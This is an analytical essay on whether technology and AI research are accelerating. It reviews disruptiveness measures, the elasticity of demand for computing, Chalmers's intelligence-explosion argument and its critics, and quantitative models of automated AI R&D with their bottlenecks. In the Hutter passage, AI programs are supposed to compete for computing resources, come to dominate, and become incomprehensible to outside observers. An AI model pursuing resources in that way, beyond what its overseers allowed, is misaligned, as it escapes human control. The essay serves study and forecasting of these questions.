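The average disruptiveness score of social science papers, measured five years after publication, fell from 0.52 for those published in 1945 to 0.04 for those published in 2010. In the physical sciences, the average fell from 0.36 to zero. Patents showed similar declines between 1980 and 2010. However, the number of highly disruptive works stayed roughly constant, so the average fell because the number of ordinary papers grew.

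Other researchers doubted that even the average had really fallen. Vincent Holst and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that if a database records no sources for a paper, b and c are both zero and the paper gets the maximum score of 1. Such gaps are much more common for older papers. If 30% of papers from 1945 had no recorded sources and the rest scored zero, the average would be 0.3. If only 1% of later papers had no recorded sources, the average would fall to 0.01 without any change in science. Holst and colleagues found that most of the decline disappeared when they left these papers out. Park, Leahey and Funk replied that a decline remained after they allowed for the problem.

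Alexander Petersen and colleagues objected separately that reference lists have grown longer. An author who cites 50 works is more likely to include one of a paper's sources than one who cites 10, and this lowers the index. Because so much of the decline is disputed, the CD index is much weaker evidence of a slowdown than the research budgets are.

### Why computing can accelerate without the economy

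Chips have kept improving quickly, even if research on them takes more effort. In *Singularity draft review (crossposted at CT)* (2005), the economist John Quiggin argued that this need not make anything else speed up. He had waited six weeks for Kurzweil's book to reach Australia by sea, about as long as his great-grandfather would have, while anyone could download shelves of books from the internet in minutes. He thought technological change outside computing had "slowed to a crawl". Americans spent more time in their cars than a generation earlier, he wrote, and biotechnology had recently produced nothing comparable to penicillin or the contraceptive pill.

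In *The Singularity Is Far*, another response to Kurzweil, Aaronson similarly found that progress in transport and energy had slowed. He also guessed that human-level AI would take many centuries or even millennia. Technologies can advance at different rates, so stagnation in aircraft and power stations is poor evidence about the pace of AI, as is progress in chips about the pace of everything else.

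Quiggin saw two ways that cheaper computing could affect the economy. Computers might go on doing much the same jobs at almost no cost, in which case their contribution to growth would gradually vanish. Or digital technology might take over more of what people produce, as it had in photography and music, and each industry would then begin to improve at the pace of Moore's law. He estimated that productivity growth in communications had been 4% or 5% a year for decades, then jumped to about 70% a year around 1990. He wrote that if productivity grew that fast in much of the economy for even a few years, most existing economic calculations would become irrelevant.

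Which of these happens depends on the elasticity of demand for computation, which measures how strongly demand responds to a lower price. If the price is p and the elasticity is ε, people buy an amount proportional to p^(−ε), so they spend an amount proportional to p^(1−ε). The table shows a computing sector that begins with 5% of all spending. The price of computation halves every two years for twenty years, while spending on everything else stays the same.

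| Elasticity | Change in spending on computing | Share of the economy after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | falls to 1/32 | 0.2% |
| 0.9 | halves | 2.6% |
| 1.0 | none | 5% |
| 1.1 | doubles | 9.5% |
| 1.5 | rises 32-fold | 63% |

Steady growth of about 3% a year therefore requires an elasticity very close to one, which Quiggin called a knife-edge. He suggested that it might stay there because in some tasks, such as weather forecasting, each further improvement takes many times more computing than the last, so even an exponential fall in its price produces only steady progress. In 2005 he estimated that the elasticity was slightly above one. He did not rule out explosive growth, and thought even a small chance of it was worth planning for.

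The economist William Nordhaus tested a similar idea in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). In his model, growth accelerates without limit if cheap information can easily replace either other goods or human labour. If it can, information's share of spending should rise, as in the lower rows of the table. Productivity growth should also speed up, and a rising share of income should go to the owners of capital, which includes computers. Only two of his seven tests supported an approaching singularity. Capital's share of income was rising, for example, but so slowly that the singularity would still be about a century away. His data predate the spread of generative AI, so they don't cover the period after machines began to do a wider range of office work.

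Quiggin reprinted his review in October 2026 as *The Singularity has been postponed*, with a subtitle that compared superhuman AI to fusion power, always twenty years away. He reprinted it again in November as *The singularity and the knife-edge*, with a new introduction. There he wrote that demand for AI was growing fast as AI became cheaper, but perhaps not fast enough to repay the companies building data centres. He thought it slightly more likely that AI would transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely unaffected, but said nobody could tell for sure. Demand over a few months is weak evidence about the elasticity because, as More had argued in 1998, businesses adapt slowly.

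### What sped up and what slowed down

| Measure | Result | Figures |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of new communications technology | sped up | 35 years for the telephone to reach a quarter of Americans, 7 for the web |
| Computing per dollar | sped up until about 2001, then slowed | doubling time fell from three years to one, then rose to about 16 months |
| Transistors on the best processors | steady | doubled about every two years from 1972 to 2022 |
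| American economic growth | steady | above 3.5% only in 2004 and 2021, between 2002 and 2024 |
| World population growth | slowed | from about 2% a year in the 1960s to under 0.9% in 2025 |
| Fall in American infant deaths | slowed | 2.9% a year from 1950 to 2000, 0.9% a year from 2000 to 2023 |
| Research productivity in the United States | fell | down by a factor of 41 since the 1930s |

The first row comes from a chart that Kurzweil offered as a better guide than the milestones, because it has an ordinary time axis and a definite threshold. The chart is good evidence that people now adopt new devices faster. But the web spread over telephone lines to computers that people already owned, while telephone companies had to string wires to every house. The chart also leaves out technologies that failed.

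The economic growth figures come from the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited*, which attributes the two fast years to a housing boom and the recovery from the pandemic. Kurzweil wrote in 2024 of a "productivity puzzle". One possible explanation is that official statistics miss much of the value of free services such as online maps. But they have always missed some of the value of new goods, such as electric light and antibiotics, so the missing part would have to be growing much faster than before to hide an acceleration.

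Infant mortality helps show whether such hidden gains are reaching people's lives. In 1915 about 100 of every 1,000 American babies died before their first birthday. The number fell to 29 by 1950, about 7 by 2000 and 5.6 by 2023. In *We Are (Still) Living in the Long Boring*, DeBoer takes such figures as a sign that progress with "bits" has not carried over to "atoms". Part of the slowdown was unavoidable, since a rate that has fallen from 100 to 7 can't fall by another 93. But several rich countries have less than half the American rate, so the United States has not reached a biological limit.

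AI itself has been improving faster in the 2020s. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarizes work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that each unit of this progress has required more research spending than the last. Bloom and colleagues had found the same pattern in chips, which kept improving as long as companies were willing to pay for it.

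## 2010 to 2025: the philosophical argument for an intelligence explosion and its critics

In 1965, I. J. Good argued that if machines took over inventing and improved themselves along the way, the result would be an intelligence explosion. Academic philosophers mostly ignored the idea until 2010, when David Chalmers set it out as numbered premises in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, so that sceptics would have to say which one they rejected.

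### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument runs as follows:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
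4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument does not support a date near 2025. Chalmers thought it more likely than not that human-level AI would exist before 2100, but said in 2010 that he would be surprised to see it within three decades. Every premise also applies only if nothing stops people or machines from using their abilities. A war, a ban or a lack of interest could stop them, and Chalmers thought a lack of will was the most likely obstacle.

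He defended the first premise mainly by arguing that the brain is a machine, which people will eventually be able to simulate closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He also argued that if evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, engineers should be able to do it faster. He gave this second argument a smaller role in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), after an objection from Carl Shulman and Bostrom. They argued that even if intelligence almost never evolves, anyone who asks how hard it is to produce must live where it evolved, so its evolution here is weak evidence of the difficulty.

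The second premise depends on how people make the first AI. Having children creates human-level intelligence, but parents have no easy way to make each generation cleverer. Simulating a brain more exactly has the same drawback, since it produces a better copy of the same mind. But engineers can usually improve a learning algorithm or train it for longer. Chalmers expected AI to come from an extendible method like this or to lead to one quickly, and the AI systems of the 2020s did come from machine learning.

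### The proportionality thesis

The third premise is Good's loop, which requires that the improvements not shrink from one machine to the next. To meet this requirement, Chalmers proposed the proportionality thesis, which holds that a gain in intelligence always brings at least a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose the best machine people can build is 10% more intelligent than they are. If the thesis holds, the machine is at least 10% better at design than they are, so it can build a machine at least 10% more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning then applies to its successor.

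The table compares this with a case where each gain is half the one before. Both cases start at 100, the level of the human designers, and have a first gain of 10.

| Generation | Each gain is 10% of the current level | Each gain is half the one before |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 115 |
| 3 | 133 | 117.5 |
| 4 | 146 | 118.75 |
| 10 | 259 | 119.98 |
| 25 | 1,083 | just under 120 |
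| 50 | 11,739 | just under 120 |
| 100 | 1,378,061 | just under 120 |

In the middle column, the level after n generations is 100 × 1.1ⁿ, which grows without limit. The last column again shows the gap in Good's argument, because the gains add up to only 20 and the level never reaches 120. The conclusion therefore depends on the proportionality thesis or something close to it.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of shrinking gains reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that he had defined each generation as better than the last by at least a fixed amount, which excludes such a series. Fixed gains are enough to avoid a limit, since a machine that started at 100 points and gained 10 every generation would reach 1,000 after 90 generations. But the definition does not show that machines would keep improving by that amount, so McDermott's doubt still applies to the thesis itself.

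Chalmers allowed that the thesis might hold only for one class of systems and for, say, a hundred generations, as long as that is enough to reach AI++. The thesis also doesn't specify how long a generation takes. If each took five years, the value in the middle column would take 125 years to pass 1,000. Chalmers expected faster hardware to shorten the later steps. In his most extreme example, he added a 10% gain in intelligence to each step of Yudkowsky's speed-doubling scenario, so both speed and intelligence grow without limit within four years, though he did not think the laws of physics would allow that.

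A teacher in an audience at Berkeley suggested a parallel argument, which Chalmers thought worth studying. If people trained a "superteacher" who was better than any existing teacher at every part of the job, including training teachers, there should be a "teaching explosion", but hardly anyone expects one. A teacher who is 10% better probably does not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the capacity of the human brain limits them all. Good's argument has the same form, so its form alone cannot establish that machines would do any better. A symposium on Chalmers's 2010 paper drew 26 articles, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators concentrated on the proportionality thesis.

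### What would count as an explosion

Whether intelligence explodes also depends on how people measure it. The computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, pointed out that exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. A change of scale can also create an explosion. Marcus Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, imagines chess programs that improve steadily until they play perfectly. If perfect play counts as 1 and the best program at time t has intelligence t, intelligence rises steadily to 1 at time 1. If the measure is 1/(1 − t) instead, the program at time 0.9 scores 10, the one at 0.99 scores 100, and the score becomes infinite at time 1, although the programs play the same games.

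Hutter and Shane Legg had earlier defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They scored it between zero and one, with the highest score going to AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can run. On that scale intelligence has a ceiling and cannot explode. Hutter doubted that people are near the ceiling but could not rule it out. He added that a tiny advantage near the top might still decide who survives, much as a fraction of a second decides a race.

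Chalmers showed that the argument needs only one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and other abilities that rise along with it. It does not need a general measure of intelligence. People can then consider each ability they care about separately. Chalmers found an explosion in the capacity to do science more plausible than one in the capacity to be happy. This matters for forecasts about ordinary life, because machines could become enormously better at programming while making much slower progress on politics or friendship.

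### Who would notice

Hutter also asked what an intelligence explosion would look like from the inside and the outside. He pictured a society of intelligent programs ("insiders") that run on ever faster computers while ordinary people ("outsiders") watch. If the whole virtual world speeds up evenly, insiders notice no change in their own lives, because their surroundings speed up as much as their thoughts do. If they can observe the real world, they see outsiders slow down almost to a halt.

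Outsiders could at first record events and replay them slowly, but at a thousand times human speed, one day of recordings would take nearly three years to watch, and eventually no recorder could keep up. Insiders would also have reasons to compress their data, and perfectly compressed data look like random noise. Hutter concluded that outsiders might see a strange transformation of matter without connecting it with intelligence. His reason for expecting an incomprehensible future differs from Vinge's, because speed and compression would prevent outsiders from understanding events even if insiders' thoughts were no deeper than those of outsiders.

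In his reply, Chalmers was more inclined to think that both groups would notice something. Insiders could compare themselves with any process that had not sped up, and better algorithms would change the quality of their thinking as well as its speed. Outsiders would at least feel the effects. Hutter had already said this about an explosion that spreads outwards, in which expanding computers compete with people for matter and energy. Hutter also thought people could predict some features of the insiders' society, even if it was incomprehensible to them. Whatever goals the designers chose, competition would favour programs that set out to gain computing resources, and these would come to dominate.

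### Thorstad's doubts about growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, which *Philosophical Studies* published online in May 2024 and in print in 2025, Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence exists and that machines may come close to the human level, but he disputes the assumption about growth. He called the growth assumptions "implausible" in a November 2022 draft and "undersupported" in the published version. He argues that supporters of an intelligence explosion have not met their burden of proof, not that an explosion is physically impossible.

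That burden is heavy because the growth they describe is so fast. If intelligence doubled every two years, it would take about twenty years to grow a thousandfold. In a model from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, it doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad gives such claims a low initial probability, so he asks for strong evidence. One answer could be that growth has sped up before. By Hanson's estimates, which Hutter quotes, the economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it and every fifteen years since the Industrial Revolution. These jumps make another one less surprising, but there have been only two, and both took longer than eighteen months.

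Thorstad also argues, as Hanson did in 1998, that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. A better angler would still face a pond with fewer easy fish, so replacing human researchers with machines would not remove the problem.

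Machines could, however, add researchers faster than ideas get harder to find. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, sets out a standard model of this:

dA/dt = k L^λ A^(1 − β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, L is the amount of research labour and k is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, any β above zero makes percentage growth slow down. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers C, then L = CA, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many researchers. Substituting this gives

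dA/dt = k C^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

Growth is faster than exponential whenever λ is greater than β. For example, if λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, then by the time A has risen 32-fold, the percentage growth rate would have doubled with AI researchers but fallen by about 82% with a fixed human workforce. Falling research productivity therefore does not rule out an explosion. Economists have to measure both exponents to find out, and they have begun to do so. Ord also notes that this is a model of ever cheaper labour, not ever greater intelligence.

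### Bottlenecks and physical limits

Thorstad also expects bottlenecks, like the physical tests that would delay even a very fast inventor. New hardware needs mines, factories and power stations, and he finds it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

Hendrik Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, supports this objection with a simulation in which artificial researchers choose ideas to test. More intelligent researchers choose better ideas, but their tests take just as long as anyone else's. A researcher who picks the best available idea 90% of the time finishes at most nine times as fast as one who does so 10% of the time. Even a researcher who always picked the best idea needed 902 units of time when tests were slow, and 9.4 when tests were a hundred times faster.

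Luuk's limit follows from his assumption that intelligence only helps a researcher choose ideas. A more intelligent researcher might also invent faster tests or learn more from each test. Luuk grants that the bottleneck is much weaker in purely digital work, which covers a large part of AI research. Training a big model still takes time and many chips, however. Bottlenecks slow growth but don't necessarily stop it, and research that went ten times faster would still fit a decade of progress into a year. Fisher and Severini reduce the question to whether innovations or bottlenecks grow faster, which no general argument can settle.

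Thorstad also points to limits on hardware, since the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. But progress can come from better software on existing chips. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, calls the evidence mixed but finds some support for the idea that software research alone could produce hyperbolic growth. Chalmers added that it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach the highest possible intelligence. Physical limits mean that growth must end, but not necessarily near the human level. If the growth in the middle column of the table stopped after a hundred generations, the last machine would still score nearly 14,000 times as much as its human designers.

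### More computing, how much more intelligence?

The most direct objection to the proportionality thesis is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best processors rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. *Against the singularity hypothesis* cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

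The choice of scale affects this result too. Chess ratings are logarithmic, and a 400-point lead means the stronger player should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores. A program that gains 400 points every few years improves in a straight line by rating, but its odds against a fixed opponent rise exponentially. Thorstad anticipates this sort of reply and says that anyone who prefers a steeper scale must explain why a machine's ability to design other machines should follow it, which neither ratings nor odds can show.

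The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, answered Thorstad and other critics in July 2025 in *Rebooting the Singularity*. When Kirk-Giannini presented the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader objected that exponentially more computing had brought only linear gains in accuracy. He replied that a company would use the extra computing to run more AI researchers on different tasks, not to make a single answer more accurate. He compared this with copying Ava, an imaginary talented engineer. Every copy of Ava is as good as the original, whereas a company that keeps hiring has to accept weaker candidates.

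The reader agreed that a few copies would help but thought that a company staffed entirely by Avas would be a "literal groupthink factory", with her blind spots built into everything it made. Copies can become less alike by studying different subjects, which partly answers this objection. If they kept making the same mistakes, extra copies would add less and λ in Ord's equation would be smaller. In the example above, a fall in λ from 0.7 to 0.4 would turn accelerating growth into slowing growth.

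### The evidence that Chalmers and Bostrom offered

Chalmers's one piece of evidence for the proportionality thesis was that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person is relatively small, but Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad answers that this is a single case from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that large gains would continue through many generations. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but worse at designing computers. The example also fails if "intelligence" is replaced with "design ability", because Turing's computers could not design anything.

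These criticisms succeed against the anecdote about Turing, but they do not show that the thesis is false. Nobody could have tested it on machines in 2010, because none could do much research. By 2026 AI systems were helping to write the code for their successors, which makes it possible to look for better evidence.

Bostrom's defence is more detailed. He wrote that

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

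where optimization power is the design effort that people and machines apply, weighted by its quality, and recalcitrance is the effort needed for each unit of improvement. If a machine's effort is proportional to its intelligence I and recalcitrance is constant, growth is exponential. Bostrom assumed that recalcitrance falls as 1/I. The rate of change is then proportional to I², which gives hyperbolic growth. He supported the assumption with Moore's law, reasoning that if roughly constant effort doubles a system's capacity every eighteen months, each added unit of capacity must be getting cheaper.

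Thorstad replies that the effort was not constant, citing Bloom and colleagues' finding that it rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. This part of his criticism is weaker than it looks, because Bostrom defines recalcitrance as the effort per unit gained, not per percentage point. At 35% a year, the number of transistors on a chip grew about 400,000-fold over those 43 years, so the effort per added transistor fell by a factor of more than 20,000. If I is the number of transistors, recalcitrance was therefore proportional to about I^(−0.78), which is not far from Bostrom's I^(−1). If machines did the research and their effort rose in proportion to I, growth would still be hyperbolic.

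The other part of Thorstad's criticism is more serious. A million times as many transistors may supply far less than a million times the design effort, because the number of transistors is not a measure of intelligence. If effort rose only with the logarithm of that number, growth would no longer be hyperbolic. With Bostrom's recalcitrance of 1/I, growth would still be faster than exponential but would not become infinite at any date. With a recalcitrance of I^(−0.78), it would be slower than exponential.

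Bostrom also listed ways in which recalcitrance might stay low. Engineers could simplify a simulated brain so that it ran faster, buy more hardware, or train a machine on the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad finds these improvements plausible but sees no reason to expect them to continue until superintelligence. Bostrom also suggested that one clever programming insight might be enough, or that a machine might suddenly become able to improve itself once its general reasoning was good enough. Thorstad says these two suggestions merely restate the hope that an explosion will happen.

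### A weaker hypothesis

Some later replies defend a more modest claim than Chalmers did. In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson distinguish weak and strong versions of the hypothesis. They think the strong version is plausible, but argue that the weak version has much better arguments for it and is nearly as worrying for AI safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes a similar position. It calls the most extreme takeoffs highly improbable but finds it credible that self-improvement could bring changes important for safety within a short time.

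A weaker version of the argument, which claims only that AI can speed up research for a while, avoids much of Thorstad's criticism, because he doubts that fast growth can continue over many orders of magnitude. But the weaker version also loses most of the argument's support for the claim that the future cannot be imagined. Chalmers defined AI++ as AI that is as far beyond people as people are beyond mice, and Vinge's comparisons with dogs and goldfish require a gap of that kind. If AI research went several times faster for a few years, people might have great trouble keeping up with the results, but the speed alone would not make the results impossible for them to understand.

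## 2020 to 2026: models of AI that speeds up AI research

Economists can express Thorstad's objection, that good ideas get harder to find, as a number. Much of the 2020s debate about an intelligence explosion depended on one such number, which shows whether doubling the research on AI software more than doubles the software's quality. If it does, and AI systems do the research, progress keeps speeding up.

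### Solomonoff's four years

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described the simplest case in 1985. In his model, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* summarizes, the first doubling of computer speed takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many fit into four years. Yudkowsky offered a scenario with the same figures in the 1998 email debate about Vinge's claim.

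In Solomonoff's loop, every doubling takes the same amount of thought. If each doubling instead takes d times as much thought as the last, it takes d/2 times as long, because the researchers are twice as fast each time. Suppose the first doubling takes two years. If d is 1.5, all the doublings fit into eight years. If d is 2, every doubling takes two years and growth is exponential. If d is 3, each doubling takes 1.5 times as long as the last, and progress slows down.

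For computer chips, d has been well below 2. According to Bloom and colleagues, the number of researchers rose 18-fold while the number of transistors on a chip doubled nearly nineteen times, so each doubling took about 17% more research than the last. Ideas got harder to find, but not fast enough to stop Solomonoff's loop. However, they measured research by spending, which covers equipment as well as people, whereas AI systems would supply only the thinking.

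### The condition for acceleration

New chips also need new factories, which take years to build. Better software can run on existing computers almost at once, so recent work concentrates on software. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, set out the case that such a loop could take off. The 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior staff from OpenAI and Anthropic. They use essentially the same equation as Ord, with E for the effective amount of research labour:

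dA/dt = A^(1 − β) E^λ

As in Ord's version, A is the quality of AI software, λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, but λ is lower if they duplicate one another's work.

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, E^λ / A^β. More labour raises it, and the progress that researchers have already made lowers it. Growth is steady when the top and bottom of the fraction rise in step, which happens when A rises in proportion to E^(λ/β). The exponent has its own symbol:

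r = λ/β

Chan and colleagues call r the returns to research effort. It is the number of times software quality eventually doubles each time research labour doubles. If r is 1.4, doubling the labour eventually makes software 2^1.4, or about 2.6, times as good.

If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, E rises in proportion to A, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β). Progress therefore accelerates if r is above 1, continues at a steady percentage rate if r equals 1, and slows down if r is below 1. (Ord's paper uses the letter r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, which happens to have the same threshold.)

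### What the estimates say

In 2025 Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from the history of three subfields of AI research. Chan and colleagues report their central estimates as between 1.2 and 1.9, so all three imply acceleration. But the 90% intervals are wide: 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of them extend below 1, so the data for those subfields are also compatible with a loop that fades out.

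To calculate the speed of progress from r, Chan and colleagues average the central estimates, which gives λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 and r = 1.39. They start from an estimate that better software alone halves the computing needed to train a model of a given ability every 4.5 months. Each doubling of A then takes 76% as long as the one before. The table compares this with other values of r, including both ends of the interval from 0.73 to 2.09, while keeping β at 1.01.

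| r | Second doubling takes | First nine doublings take | A becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 5.4 months | 98 months | never |
| 1.00 | 4.5 months | 41 months | never |
| 1.39 | 3.4 months | 17 months | after 19 months |
| 2.09 | 2.1 months | 8.4 months | after 8.4 months |

Nine doublings make the software 512 times as good. If r is 1.39, progress is then more than ten times as fast as at the start, so what used to take a year takes about five weeks. If r is 0.73, the same improvement takes more than eight years.

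The value of 1.40 for λ is odd because it implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, while the economic theory behind the equation puts λ at 1 or below. If λ is only 1 and r stays at 1.39, β must be 0.72, and progress takes about 23 months to become ten times as fast, instead of 17. The time changes even though r does not, because the speed depends on the difference between the two exponents, while the threshold depends only on their ratio.

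Other problems could bias the estimates of r in either direction. The data come from years when companies were also using far more computing power, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from hardware. For example, the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, improves large training runs much more than small ones. If the stock of computers were fixed, r would then be lower than its historical value. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, such as better ways of using tools. Ho and Whitfill also measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers in a subfield, which leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose ideas helped.

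It is also unclear what A should measure. The published estimates use the efficiency of training a model, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the cost of running a trained model. Nobody knows whether r is the same for both. Chan and colleagues call the assumption that a more capable model counts as proportionally more researchers "potentially questionable". A brilliant researcher might be worth more than any number of mediocre ones, and the assumption would then understate the feedback.

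### Enormous growth without a singularity

In this model, A becomes infinite at some date whenever r is above 1. That result depends on treating the feedback as instantaneous. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* replaces the smooth curve with separate trips round the feedback loop. The nth trip takes a time Tₙ, called the generation time, and adds ΔAₙ to the capability of the software. Ord proves that A becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if both of these hold:

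- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … has a finite total.
- ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without limit.

The first condition means that infinitely many trips fit into a finite period, and the second means that together they raise A above every finite level. Both conditions must hold, however easily one of them is met. Solomonoff's loop meets both because the waits add up to four years and the computer's speed doubles each time.

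Growth can be enormous and still not meet the first condition. Suppose the nth trip takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A rises to 2, then 8, then 2,048, and then to a number with 620 digits. These four trips take 25 months. But the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … grows without limit, so only finitely many trips fit into any finite period, and there is no singularity because A is finite at every date.

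A singularity can also be slow. Suppose the nth trip takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds 1/n to A. Both conditions hold, and A becomes infinite after about 101 years. If A starts at 1, it is only about 70 at year 50.

Ord thinks generation times probably have a minimum, since some steps in building a better AI system will always take time. If each generation brings the same percentage gain, growth would speed up while machines replaced people, settle into a much faster exponential once the generation time reached its minimum, and finally level off. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reaches a compatible result with a different equation. If each improvement takes a fixed time to reach the AI researchers, however short, A never becomes infinite. With r at 1.39 and a delay of three months, the number of digits in A still doubles about every six months in the long run,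 which would take growth to any physical limit within a few years.

A measure of AI ability can reach infinity without the AI's abilities becoming unlimited. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, rates them by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. A system that stopped making mistakes on the kinds of task in the test would have an infinite score, but it might still learn more slowly than people do or lack abilities that the test doesn't cover.

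### Why the date stays uncertain

Li and colleagues also ask how well anyone could predict the date of an explosion if the growth law were known exactly, taking the averages λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 as given. In their model, progress comes as separate ideas, each of which improves the software by the same percentage. The wait for the next idea is random, but the average wait shrinks as the software improves. This randomness affects when an explosion occurs, but whether one occurs still depends on whether r is above 1.

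The table gives the number of months from the start until A becomes infinite. It also shows when an observer could first tell this accelerating growth from steady exponential growth, with at most a 5% chance of error either way.

| Each idea improves the software by | Average date | 90% range of dates | Ideas the observer must see | Average date of detection | Average time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
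| 1% | 16.7 | 15.5 to 17.9 | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 17.0 | 13.4 to 21.0 | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 months |
| 100% | 19.0 | 9.7 to 31.9 | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 months |
| 900% | 25.2 | 6.9 to 57.0 | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 months |

The date is fairly predictable if progress consists of many small ideas, because the random waits average out. If progress depends on a few breakthroughs, one long wait can push the date back, and a run of short ones can bring it forward by a year. Nobody has measured the size of a typical idea in AI research. Li and colleagues offer the dates as illustrations of the mathematics, not as forecasts.

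Waiting narrows the forecast range in days but never in proportion to the time left, because after each idea the same process repeats, only faster. When each idea doubles the quality of the software, the 90% range for the time left runs from 2.1 to 7.1 times the current expected doubling time. That is roughly 10 to 32 months when the doubling time is 4.5 months, and two to seven weeks once it has fallen to a week.

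A government that needs twelve months to prepare and wants a 95% chance of being ready would have to begin while the expected doubling time is still at least 5.6 months. Chan and colleagues' calculation starts from a doubling time of 4.5 months, so on these assumptions the government would already be late when the loop began.

The detection dates are also optimistic, because the observer in the model knows the starting rate and how much each idea would speed up research if growth were accelerating, and sees every idea as it arrives. Real observers see only papers, product releases and whatever else companies choose to publish. Li and colleagues estimate, without proving it, that detection would take about 1.6 times as many ideas if the observer did not know the starting rate. The early parts of hyperbolic and exponential curves are almost identical, as the reciprocal table in the first section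 showed, and the random waits between ideas in this model make them even harder to tell apart.

Uncertainty about r makes the date even harder to predict. Li and colleagues use a probability distribution for r matched to the interval from 0.73 to 2.09, which gives a 74% chance that r is above 1. If it is, the median date of the explosion in the version without random waits is about 17 months away, but there is a 15% chance that the explosion is more than five years away and a 7% chance that it is more than ten. The average time until the explosion is infinite, even though the explosion is certain to come when r is above 1, because values of r just above 1 put the date extremely far in the future.

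Very rapid change can therefore be hard to date, even for someone who understands the process perfectly. This supports part of the claim about unpredictability, but not the claim that the result is inconceivable, since a person may know what will happen without knowing the month.

### Computing power and other bottlenecks

An AI company that automated its research could have far more researchers than the thousands of people that leading AI companies employ now. Chan and colleagues calculate that OpenAI's computers can generate about ten trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day, and that an AI system uses about 500,000 on a research task lasting up to eight hours. That would be enough for 20 million artificial researchers, if expert-level systems took no more computing power to run than today's. Chan and colleagues allow for an error of a factor of ten in either direction.

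But researchers need computers to test their ideas, and the number of computers would not grow with the workforce. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied this limit in 2025 and found that the little data available suggest software alone cannot produce an explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Suppose a useful experiment takes 1% of the computing that goes into a company's best model. If better algorithms double the efficiency of the software, and the company uses the gain to train a stronger model with the same amount of computing, the next experiment still takes 1% of that amount. The company could then run no more experiments than before, even if its workforce grew from a thousand researchers to a million.

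The limit is much weaker if small experiments reliably predict what works in large models. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and better research might let them extrapolate more. But some ideas, such as the transformer, work only at large scale. Chan and colleagues say that settling the question requires more data, most of which the companies hold.

Tasks that AI systems cannot do are another obstacle. If machines did 90% of the research instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only ten times as fast. For the acceleration to continue, the share that people do has to keep shrinking. In a 2026 model by Tom Davidson and three economists, automation could in principle cause an explosion despite such tasks, if it advances quickly enough in both software and hardware research. It is still unclear which tasks will be hard to automate.

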